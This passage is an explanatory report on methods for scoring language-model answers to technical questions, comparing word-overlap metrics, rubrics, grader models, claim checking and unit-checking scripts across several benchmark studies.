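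ROUGE-2 did much better and matched the grader model on two of the three sets. This is probably because the software splits Chinese into single characters, so ROUGE-2 counts pairs of characters, and many Chinese terms are two characters long. For example, one doctor's reply about a skin problem is only "consider plantar wart (跖疣)", and an answer that contains that pair of characters probably has the right diagnosis. ROUGE-L also gives credit for common characters scattered through the text, which are weak evidence of a correct diagnosis. Yim and colleagues similarly suggest that BERTScore did well on the skin and general questions because those answers were short.

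This is encouraging for engineering questions whose answer is a single standard term, such as "cavitation" or "water hammer", but it doesn't extend to longer advice. On wound care, ROUGE-2 fell to 0.15 while the grader model stayed at 0.39.

Even the best of these correlations, a Pearson correlation of 0.40 for ROUGE-2 on skin conditions, is modest and leaves 84% of the variation in the expert's marks unexplained. Some of that variation is the expert's own inconsistency, which no automatic score could predict. The size of this inconsistency can't be estimated because only one person, a medical graduate who was not practising, marked the Chinese answers. The three-point scale also produces many ties, which make high correlations harder to reach. However, asking whether an answer is consistent with the reference favours scores that compare the two.

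The researchers also tested how well each score predicted which of two answers the expert preferred, or whether the expert had rated them equally. On skin conditions, GPT-4o was right 54% of the time and ROUGE-2 27%, even though their correlations were the same. This comparison is a little unfair to ROUGE-2 because the researchers counted two answers as tied if their scores were within 0.05, while GPT-4o used the expert's three-point scale and so could match ties exactly.

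In the English sets, medical specialists rated the overall quality of answers to the skin and wound questions. ROUGE-L's correlation with their ratings was 0.20 on skin conditions and 0.15 on wound care, compared with 0.38 on both for GPT-4o.

In another experiment in the study, the researchers scored the reference answers themselves. Each wound-care question had three, so they took one away and scored it against the other two, as if a model had written it. They then compared these scores with those of GPT-4o's answers, which they scored against all three.

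| Answer | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, medical expert | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| English, GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Chinese, medical expert | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Chinese, GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The medical experts accepted nearly all of each other's answers, but those answers had a BLEU score of only 0.05 in English. In Chinese, GPT-4o had more than twice the experts' ROUGE-L but a much lower mark for content. An extra reference gives GPT-4o a small advantage but is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. If two petroleum engineers explained how to control a well, their answers might also overlap little, and we could not then judge a model's safety from a low BLEU score.

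### Factual scores in finance, law and medicine

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, *KnowMT-Bench*, on 13 models, including several open ones. They wrote or collected 801 questions on finance, law and medicine, and broke the reference answers into 4,467 facts that a good answer should contain. One language model splits each model's answer into separate statements. Another checks which statements the reference supports and which of the required facts the answer includes. The factual score combines the share of supported statements with the share of included facts, the way ROUGE-L combines precision and recall.

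This study is less direct than the medical one because models do the marking instead of people. The researchers checked the second model against human labels for 1,687 judgements and found good but imperfect agreement, with a score of 83.6%.

Overlap and factual scores tend to rise together. Across the 13 models, when each question stands alone, the correlation with the factual score works out at about 0.5 for BLEU-4 and 0.3 for ROUGE-L. That is some evidence in favour of overlap scores, but a firm choosing between particular models could still go badly wrong:

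| Model | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Factual score | Tokens per correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 23.5 | 29.0 | 226 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 18.7 | 28.2 | 280 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 3.7 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 404 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 1.6 | 13.2 | 21.6 | 604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5 | 12.4 | 23.4 | 674 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same BLEU-4 score, but their factual scores are about 10 points apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro has less than half of Llama's BLEU-4 score but a higher factual score.

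Chen and colleagues found that overlap scores consistently undervalue models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored only the final answers, without the reasoning, so they suspect that the training also changes how the models word those answers. A simpler explanation, suggested by the last column of the table, is that these models use far more words for each correct fact. Reasoning training seems to improve engineering calculations, so a firm that ranked models by BLEU-4 could reject the ones that do those calculations best.

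Even without the three models that the study identifies as reasoning at length, the correlation between BLEU-4 and the factual score is still only about 0.5.

Overlap scores did better at detecting a change in the same model. The researchers also asked each question at the end of a longer conversation, which usually made the answers worse. The factual score fell for 12 of the 13 models, and BLEU-4 fell for all 13. BLEU could therefore be of some use to a developer who wants a quick sign of whether one change to a model made its answers worse. It is less reliable for measuring how much worse they got. For GPT-4o, BLEU-4 fell by 24% and the factual score by only 3%.

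### How the references change the score

Two studies of the same Reddit questions show how much an overlap score depends on the reference text. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, February 2026) reported BLEU-1 scores, which measure single-word matches, of 0.57% to 7.58% for four open models. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, June 2026) reported 21.09% to 22.63% for five.

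Better models do not explain the difference. The same five researchers wrote both papers, and both drew 15,000 questions from the same 132,728 posts made in September 2025. After removing questions that a model refused to answer, they had 11,515 in February and 11,528 in June. Both studies asked for answers of under 50 words, and two of the models appear in both:

| | February | June |
|---|---|---|
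| References for each question | One summary of people's replies, written by Llama 3.1 8B | Every direct reply, with a median of 14 |
| Score used | Match with the summary | Best match with any reply |
| Mistral-7B | 6.17% | 21.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.58% | 22.04% |

The scores of these two models roughly tripled, mainly because the references changed. With 14 or more replies to choose from, one will probably share a few common words with almost any answer. The replies are also short, averaging 19 words, which is close to the length of the models' answers.

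The June study measured how much of the score comes from such accidental matches by pairing each question with a model's answer to a different question and scoring that answer. These mismatched answers averaged 16.6% on BLEU-1, more than twice the best February score for answers to the right question. Only about 5 of the 22 points in the June scores therefore depend on whether the answer relates to the question.

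Still, every model scored higher with the right questions than with the wrong ones on every version of BLEU and ROUGE, so overlap can, on average, distinguish relevant answers from irrelevant ones. It was much worse at ranking the models. Their differences on BLEU-1 were negligible, and on ROUGE-L the models with shorter answers mostly scored higher. The two models that averaged 12 and 15 words scored 21% to 22%, and the three that averaged 27 to 33 words scored 17% to 18%. The five models may be about equally good, since their grades from three grader models also differed little.

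Neither Reddit study had people rate the models' answers, and most of the questions ask for opinions or experiences, so the results cannot show whether overlap detects factual errors. The results still give firms a reason to check the number and type of references before comparing BLEU scores from two papers.

A firm can also easily repeat the mismatch test on its own bank by shuffling the answers among the questions and recalculating the scores. If the average hardly drops, the score mostly reflects general vocabulary. A large drop is only weak evidence that the score measures correctness, because wrong engineering answers are usually about the right subject, as the wrong answers about the relief valve were.

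### Questions with only one acceptable wording

Word overlap works best when the model has to reproduce a fixed text. Most of the racing-car questions (1,192) ask the model to quote a numbered rule exactly. Doris and colleagues scored the answers by the balanced average of precision and recall for single words, ignoring word order. GPT-4o scored 0.89 with the whole rulebook in its prompt and 0.19 with simple retrieval. The researchers read some of the replies and found that the retrieval system had often failed to supply the rule and that the model had reported this, so the low score reflected a real fault.

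The MCERF system, which was better at finding the right page, raised GPT-4o's score to 0.61. With GPT-5-mini and an added keyword search, the score reached 0.95. Differences this large help in choosing a retrieval system, and they have little to do with style because the only right answer is the rule itself.

Here also, a quotation with a wrong number can score high. One rule reads, "The vehicle must have a minimum wheelbase of 1525 mm." The scoring software drops "the" and "a", leaving eight words. A model that quotes the rule with 1425 mm gets seven of them right and scores 0.875, almost the same as GPT-4o's average when given the whole rulebook. A firm testing how well a model quotes its standards can use word overlap to find missing or mistaken passages, but it should also use a script to check that every number matches the original.

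## Grading written answers with experts, rubrics and other models

Grading a written answer requires checking its meaning, or at least its key facts. Suppose a question asks at what pressure a vessel's relief valve should open, and why. The reference answer is "at the design pressure, 1.5 MPa, so that the vessel does not burst". A model writes "at the design pressure, 1.5 kPa, to keep the vessel from bursting". The wrong unit makes the pressure a thousand times too low, so the valve would open almost as soon as the vessel came under pressure.

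### Five ways to mark one answer

In expert marking, an engineer reads and marks the answer, preferably without knowing which model wrote it. A second engineer marks it independently, and a third settles any large difference between their marks. An engineer would probably picture what the valve would do and fail the example at once. Engineers can also accept a correct answer that the reference leaves out, such as the clogged strainer in the earlier question about cavitation.

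A rubric is a list of points, each worth a set number of marks. The testers write it before they see any answers, and a person or a model then checks whether each point is present. A rubric for the valve question might give two marks for the pressure and its unit, one for naming the design pressure and one for the reason. The example answer would earn two marks out of four, which is too many for an answer that makes the valve useless. An engineering rubric therefore needs a rule that certain errors fail the whole answer.

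A grader model receives the question, the reference answer, the answer to be marked and instructions, which often include a rubric. It returns a mark and a short reason. It may miss an error such as "kPa" written for "MPa", so the tester has to check the grader on answers with known errors.

Claim checking splits the text into single statements before judging it. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version from the RAGAS toolkit. A language model splits both the answer and the reference into claims, then checks each list against the other text. The score is the balanced average of precision and recall, as in the factual scores for finance, law and medicine in the previous section. The example makes three claims: the valve opens at the design pressure, that pressure is 1.5 kPa, and this prevents bursting. Two are right, so precision, recall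 and the score are all 0.67. The score would change if the model split the sentence differently.

A script can check the answer directly by finding the number and unit, converting them and comparing the result with the reference. It converts 1.5 kPa to 1,500 Pa and 1.5 MPa to 1,500,000 Pa, so it rejects the answer. Like the unit-converting script in the section on BLEU and ROUGE, it would miss an added "not". It also cannot distinguish absolute pressure from pressure relative to the atmosphere, which differ by about 0.1 MPa, unless the answer specifies which is meant.

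Testers can also write unit rules into a grader's instructions. The finance prompt in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) has separate sub-scores for the number and for its units and scale. Without clear rules, a grader may treat a difference in units as an error. In a test on statistics exams, *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a model's feedback to students was that a coefficient of 0.3021 was wrong and that the actual number was 30 cents, probably because the template solution gave the coefficient in cents.

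### PetroBench's two graders

Wang and colleagues used two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to grade answers to PetroBench's 600 written questions. Each grader marked nine answers per question, eight from the tested models and one human-written reference answer. The final mark was the mean of the two graders' marks. If the marks differed by more than one point out of ten, an expert reviewed the answer.

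Eight petroleum engineers chose the weight of each quality in two rounds of anonymous scoring:

| Quality | Short answers | Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 25% |
| Completeness | – | 20% |
| Conciseness | 25% | 15% |
| Logic | 15% | 10% |
| Relevance | 15% | – |
| Applicability | – | 10% |
| Professional depth | – | 10% |
| Timeliness | – | 10% |
| Total | 95% | 100% |

The short-answer weights add up to only 0.95, so either the paper has a misprint or a perfect short answer scores 9.5. Dividing every score by 0.95 would not change the ranking on short answers.

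Accuracy has a surprisingly low weight, particularly for definitions. Wang and colleagues partly make up for this with a veto. If an answer breaks a physical law or contains a critical dimensional error, it gets zero for accuracy and at most 2 points in total.

The veto is a good idea, but it may not cover the relief valve answer, because "1.5 kPa" has the right dimensions (kPa and MPa are both units of pressure) and breaks no physical law. Suppose a grader does not apply the veto and gives the answer 2 out of 10 for accuracy and full marks for everything else. The total is 0.40 × 2 + 0.55 × 10, or 6.3. That is close to the average of 6.47 on short questions for PetroBench's human reference answers, which the bank treats as correct.

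The references' low average is a warning sign. All eight models beat it on short answers, scoring from 7.10 to 8.18. On definitions, the references averaged 6.78 and six models beat them. The other two, Doubao (6.75) and GPT-5.4 (6.74), scored slightly below the references, although Wang and colleagues write that all models outperformed the references on open-ended questions.

Wang and colleagues attribute the models' higher scores mainly to the graders seeing the models' reasoning, while the references gave only conclusions. This is plausible, since the graders were instructed to examine the reasoning and mark down faulty logic. The other qualities probably matter too. If the short references had received full marks for accuracy, worth 4.0 points, they would have earned only 2.47 of the remaining 5.5. Readers cannot check this because the paper gives only weighted totals. They accept that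 graders may favour long, well-structured and fluent answers.

A mark of 8.18 therefore does not mean that 82% of an answer is right, but the paper converts these marks to percentages and averages them with choice and judgement accuracy to produce its overall ranking.

Experts review only the answers on which the graders disagree, so they miss errors that both graders make. If both overlook "kPa", no engineer sees the answer. Shared errors seem to be common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 errors that a specialised grading model had made with high confidence. Three language models gave 252 verdicts on the same items and repeated the error in 218 of them, compared with about 121 expected. Some of these apparent errors may arise because the human label did not follow the rubric's wording. Even so, a firm that copies PetroBench's scheme should have an engineer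 read a random sample of the answers on which the graders agree.

### Rubrics for open-ended problems

Some engineering problems have no single reference answer. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 43 such problems from modelling competitions, keeping only those with official scoring criteria. A language model drafted each problem's rubric from these criteria, two reviewers with engineering backgrounds checked it, and competition prizewinners settled disagreements. The rubrics give up to ten points for each of four abilities: extracting the relevant information, applying engineering knowledge, weighing competing objectives and handling uncertainty.

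In one problem, the secondary stations in a weather network successfully send or receive a message only 80% of the time. The solution has to give at least a 97% chance of success within eight minutes. One model calculated that an average of 3.2 out of 4 reports would arrive but never worked out the chance of success. It scored 0 out of 10 for handling uncertainty and 1.25 overall. The sub-scores and the reasons given for them show an engineer why the answer failed, which a single mark would not.

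GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers, and people with engineering backgrounds reviewed and corrected the marks. Zhou and colleagues also report what the graders and people gave separately:

| Solver | Corrected marks | Graders alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solvers | 8.73 | 8.70 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.11 | 7.05 | 7.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 6.29 | 6.36 | 6.40 |
| GLM-4-32B (open) | 5.62 | 5.86 | 5.76 |
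| Qwen2.5-72B (open) | 4.94 | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (open) | 3.20 | 3.11 | 3.37 |

For all 16 models and the human solvers, the model graders' average mark was within 0.33 points of the human graders' average. This is good evidence that model graders with a detailed rubric can compare models fairly well. It does not show that they mark individual answers correctly, because marks that are too high and too low cancel out in an average. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also marked their own answers, but the human graders gave both models slightly higher averages than the model graders did.

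The human scores come from award-winning competition entries and, for a reworded version of the problems, from top students, so an average engineer would probably score lower. The models are also old by now, and current ones may score much closer to the humans.

Models that did well on EngiBench's structured questions generally also did well on its open-ended ones. However, Llama 4 did well on the structured questions but scored below the much smaller GLM-4-9B on the open-ended ones.

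Zhou and colleagues used the same two graders for the structured questions, which have one right answer. On a sample of 300, manual checks confirmed 98.67% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 98.33% of Gemini's. But for questions that are mainly calculation, the grading prompt does not require units to match, so a grader that followed it literally would accept 1.5 kPa for 1.5 MPa. A firm that reuses the prompt should change that line.

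### What the 1.7% in the ERI benchmark measures

In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Mini to write 57,750 questions with reference answers. The questions cover nine fields, from civil engineering to fire science, and seven kinds of task, such as calculation, design and troubleshooting. The researchers tested seven models on more than 5,000 questions each. Three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral compared each answer with the reference and graded it from 1 to 5.

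GPT-5 averaged 4.48, and the best open model, DeepSeek V3.1, averaged 4.30. Mistral 7B scored 3.81, just above the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 3.75. Llama 3.1 8B came last with 2.96.

The graders differed in strictness. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.41 points below the overall mean and Mistral Small 3 averaged 0.29 above it. That 0.70-point difference is larger than the gap between DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral 7B. The difference between graders was similar for every tested model, so the ranking stayed the same with every grader. But a firm cannot compare its model's score of 4.1 with a published 3.9 unless both scores come from the same grader and prompt.

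A model wrote the reference answers, so some may be wrong. Naser and colleagues reason that strong models would usually answer correctly even when the reference was wrong, and that graders would then give them low scores for disagreeing with it. They therefore counted the questions on which the strongest models scored 3 or less. They call the resulting share, 1.7% of all questions, an upper bound on faulty references.

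This figure does not measure grader error or set a secure upper bound on faulty references. Suppose a reference wrongly says 1.5 kPa and GPT-5 correctly answers 1.5 MPa. If the graders miss the difference, GPT-5 gets a high mark and nobody flags the question. GPT-5 might also make the same mistake as the reference. The paper argues that the question writer, tested models and graders share no training pipeline, but OpenAI made GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 and one of the graders.

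Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a sample. If an engineer read 175 randomly chosen references and found no errors, the firm could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.7% of all the references were wrong. The same calculation works for a grader's marks.

### Planting errors to test the graders

Gharsallah and colleagues tested graders on answers with known errors. They took 100 general-knowledge questions with long answers, mostly from Wikipedia, and had a language model write five versions of each answer. One was a faithful paraphrase, and the other four contained more and more false details. In an answer about American independence, the mildest false version moved the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776. The next also changed the year to 1781, and only the worst replaced British rule with Spanish rule.

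If a method notices the errors, its score should fall at each step, giving a correlation with the error level close to −1.

| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader with reference | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Grader with reference | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Grader with reference | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Grader with reference | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
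| Claim checking (RAGAS) | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim checking, separate checker | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claim checking, separate checker | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Claim checking followed the errors more closely than any of the six graders tested. Llama 3.3 70B, which was used in both methods, did better when it only split the text into claims and a small model checked them. The small model was trained to detect whether one statement follows from another. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading, had the weakest correlations.

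The test suits claim checking, however, because both count false details. The independence question asked whom the United States won its independence from, and the three milder versions still answered it correctly. A grader that gave them credit for that would look insensitive to errors. Engineering answers often have the opposite problem, because one false detail matters more than everything else. Claim checking works as intended on the valve answer and still gives it 0.67.

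The experiments date from 2025, so the graders are also old, and nobody has repeated this test on engineering answers. A firm can do so with the pairs of right and wrong answers suggested earlier for testing overlap software, counting how many wrong answers the grader passes and how many right ones it fails.

### Length, style and model family

Early grader models tended to prefer longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer graders, including several open ones, by asking them to choose one answer from each pair. The correlation between the difference in length and the grader's choice was below 0.011 for all 21 graders.

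*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested for this bias more directly by padding answers. Three of its five graders, including a Llama model, preferred the padded version, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. All five usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one had lost content. The two studies can both be right, because the longer answer in an ordinary pair may also contain more information, which makes a preference for padding hard to isolate.

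Graders may also favour models from their own family. This is difficult to measure because those models' answers may actually be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, therefore compared the support that different graders gave to the same answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen grader and 54.4% from the others. Across model families, the extra support from a family's own grader ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

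Familiar wording probably explains much of this effect. Text from a grader's own family was easier for it to predict, and controlling for that removed 61% of the measured preference. Hiding the model's name should therefore have little effect, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doing so removed only about 8% of graders' bias towards their own answers in a test on medical answers. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference for any of three models, including Llama and Qwen.

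In PetroBench, a Claude model and a GPT model marked answers from their own model families. GPT-5.4 came last on definitions, so it seems unlikely that the GPT grader inflated its score by much. Claude Opus 4.6 came first by only 0.2 points, a lead that modest inflation by the Claude grader could explain. Publishing each grader's marks separately would help to show whether either grader favoured its own family.

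### Agreement with experts

Raw agreement between a grader and experts can mislead, just as raw accuracy on judgement questions can, because a grader that passes every answer will agree with the experts often if most answers are right. Cohen's kappa and Scott's π both correct for chance agreement, and kappa is 0 for such a grader.

Model graders do very well on short factual answers with a clear reference. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people checked 400 such answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. Kappa was 0.97 between Gemini and one person, 0.93 between Gemini and the other, and 0.95 between the two people.

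The closest evidence on long technical answers comes from university exams. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) tested LLM graders on a computer-vision exam that two people had marked for each of 570 students. The best of 171 combinations of models and settings had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35, while the two people differed by an average of 2.61. But a firm would not know in advance which combination to choose.

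Results depended heavily on the prompt. On a second exam, in machine learning, adding an introductory instruction made ten models worse and seven better. Fine-tuning with LoRA on about 3,900 marked answers from the two exams largely removed this sensitivity and brought five small open models to at least the level of a human marker. A firm with a long record of marked exams could try the same. A cheaper option is to write a better rubric. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), a study of 1,200 answers, a better rubric improved agreement with human markers for every model tested.

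The direction of a grader's errors matters as much as its rate of agreement. For the three best small open graders in *SLMJury* (2026), about 60% to 65% of errors were wrong answers that they accepted. A grader in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) leaned further toward accepting, crediting 10.4% of checklist points that were missing from the answers but rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might have substantially reduced the errors.

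Other graders are too strict with detailed answers. On legal questions, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that a grader tended to reject answers more detailed than a brief reference, but often accepted vague ones that lacked essential names. A correct engineering answer could similarly lose marks for adding a safety margin that the reference omits.

### Cost, repeatability and blind spots

Suppose a firm tests eight models on 300 written questions, producing 2,400 answers. An engineer who spends five minutes on each would need 200 hours to grade them. If a model grades them instead and reads 1,000 tokens per answer, the input would cost $0.36 with the open model GPT-oss 120B and $12 with Claude Opus 4.6, at the April 2026 prices listed by Norman and colleagues. The grader's replies cost extra, especially if it reasons at length.

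| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Main blind spot | Result for "1.5 kPa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert marking | About 200 hours | Markers differ | Fatigue and personal judgement | Almost certainly fails |
| Rubric | Time to write it, plus marking | Usually better than unguided marking | Errors that no line covers | 2 out of 4, or 0 with a fail rule |
| Grader model | A few dollars | High with a fixed model and settings | Shared errors and preferences | Uncertain |
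| Claim checking | Several model calls per answer | Depends on how the text is split | All claims count equally | 0.67 |
| Number and unit script | Time to write it | Exact | Everything except the number and unit | Fails |

A grader can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated tests, but both clearly favoured an answer because of its position in the pair. Marking answers one at a time avoids this bias. An open grader has the advantage that a firm can reuse the same version when it tests next year's models.

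Norman and colleagues also show that a good general grader may be poor at judging correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 at predicting which answers people preferred, but twentieth when one answer was objectively correct. Its kappa on the second test was 0.28, compared with 0.72 for Kimi K2.5, another open model, and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The methods work best together because they miss different errors. A firm can run the script on every answer that should contain a number and have a grader check the rest of the content against a rubric. Engineers read the answers on which the script and grader disagree, plus a random sample of those that passed both. Reading a sample of 175 passed answers takes about 15 hours, and if the engineers find no errors in it, the firm can be reasonably confident that fewer than 2% of all passed answers are wrong.
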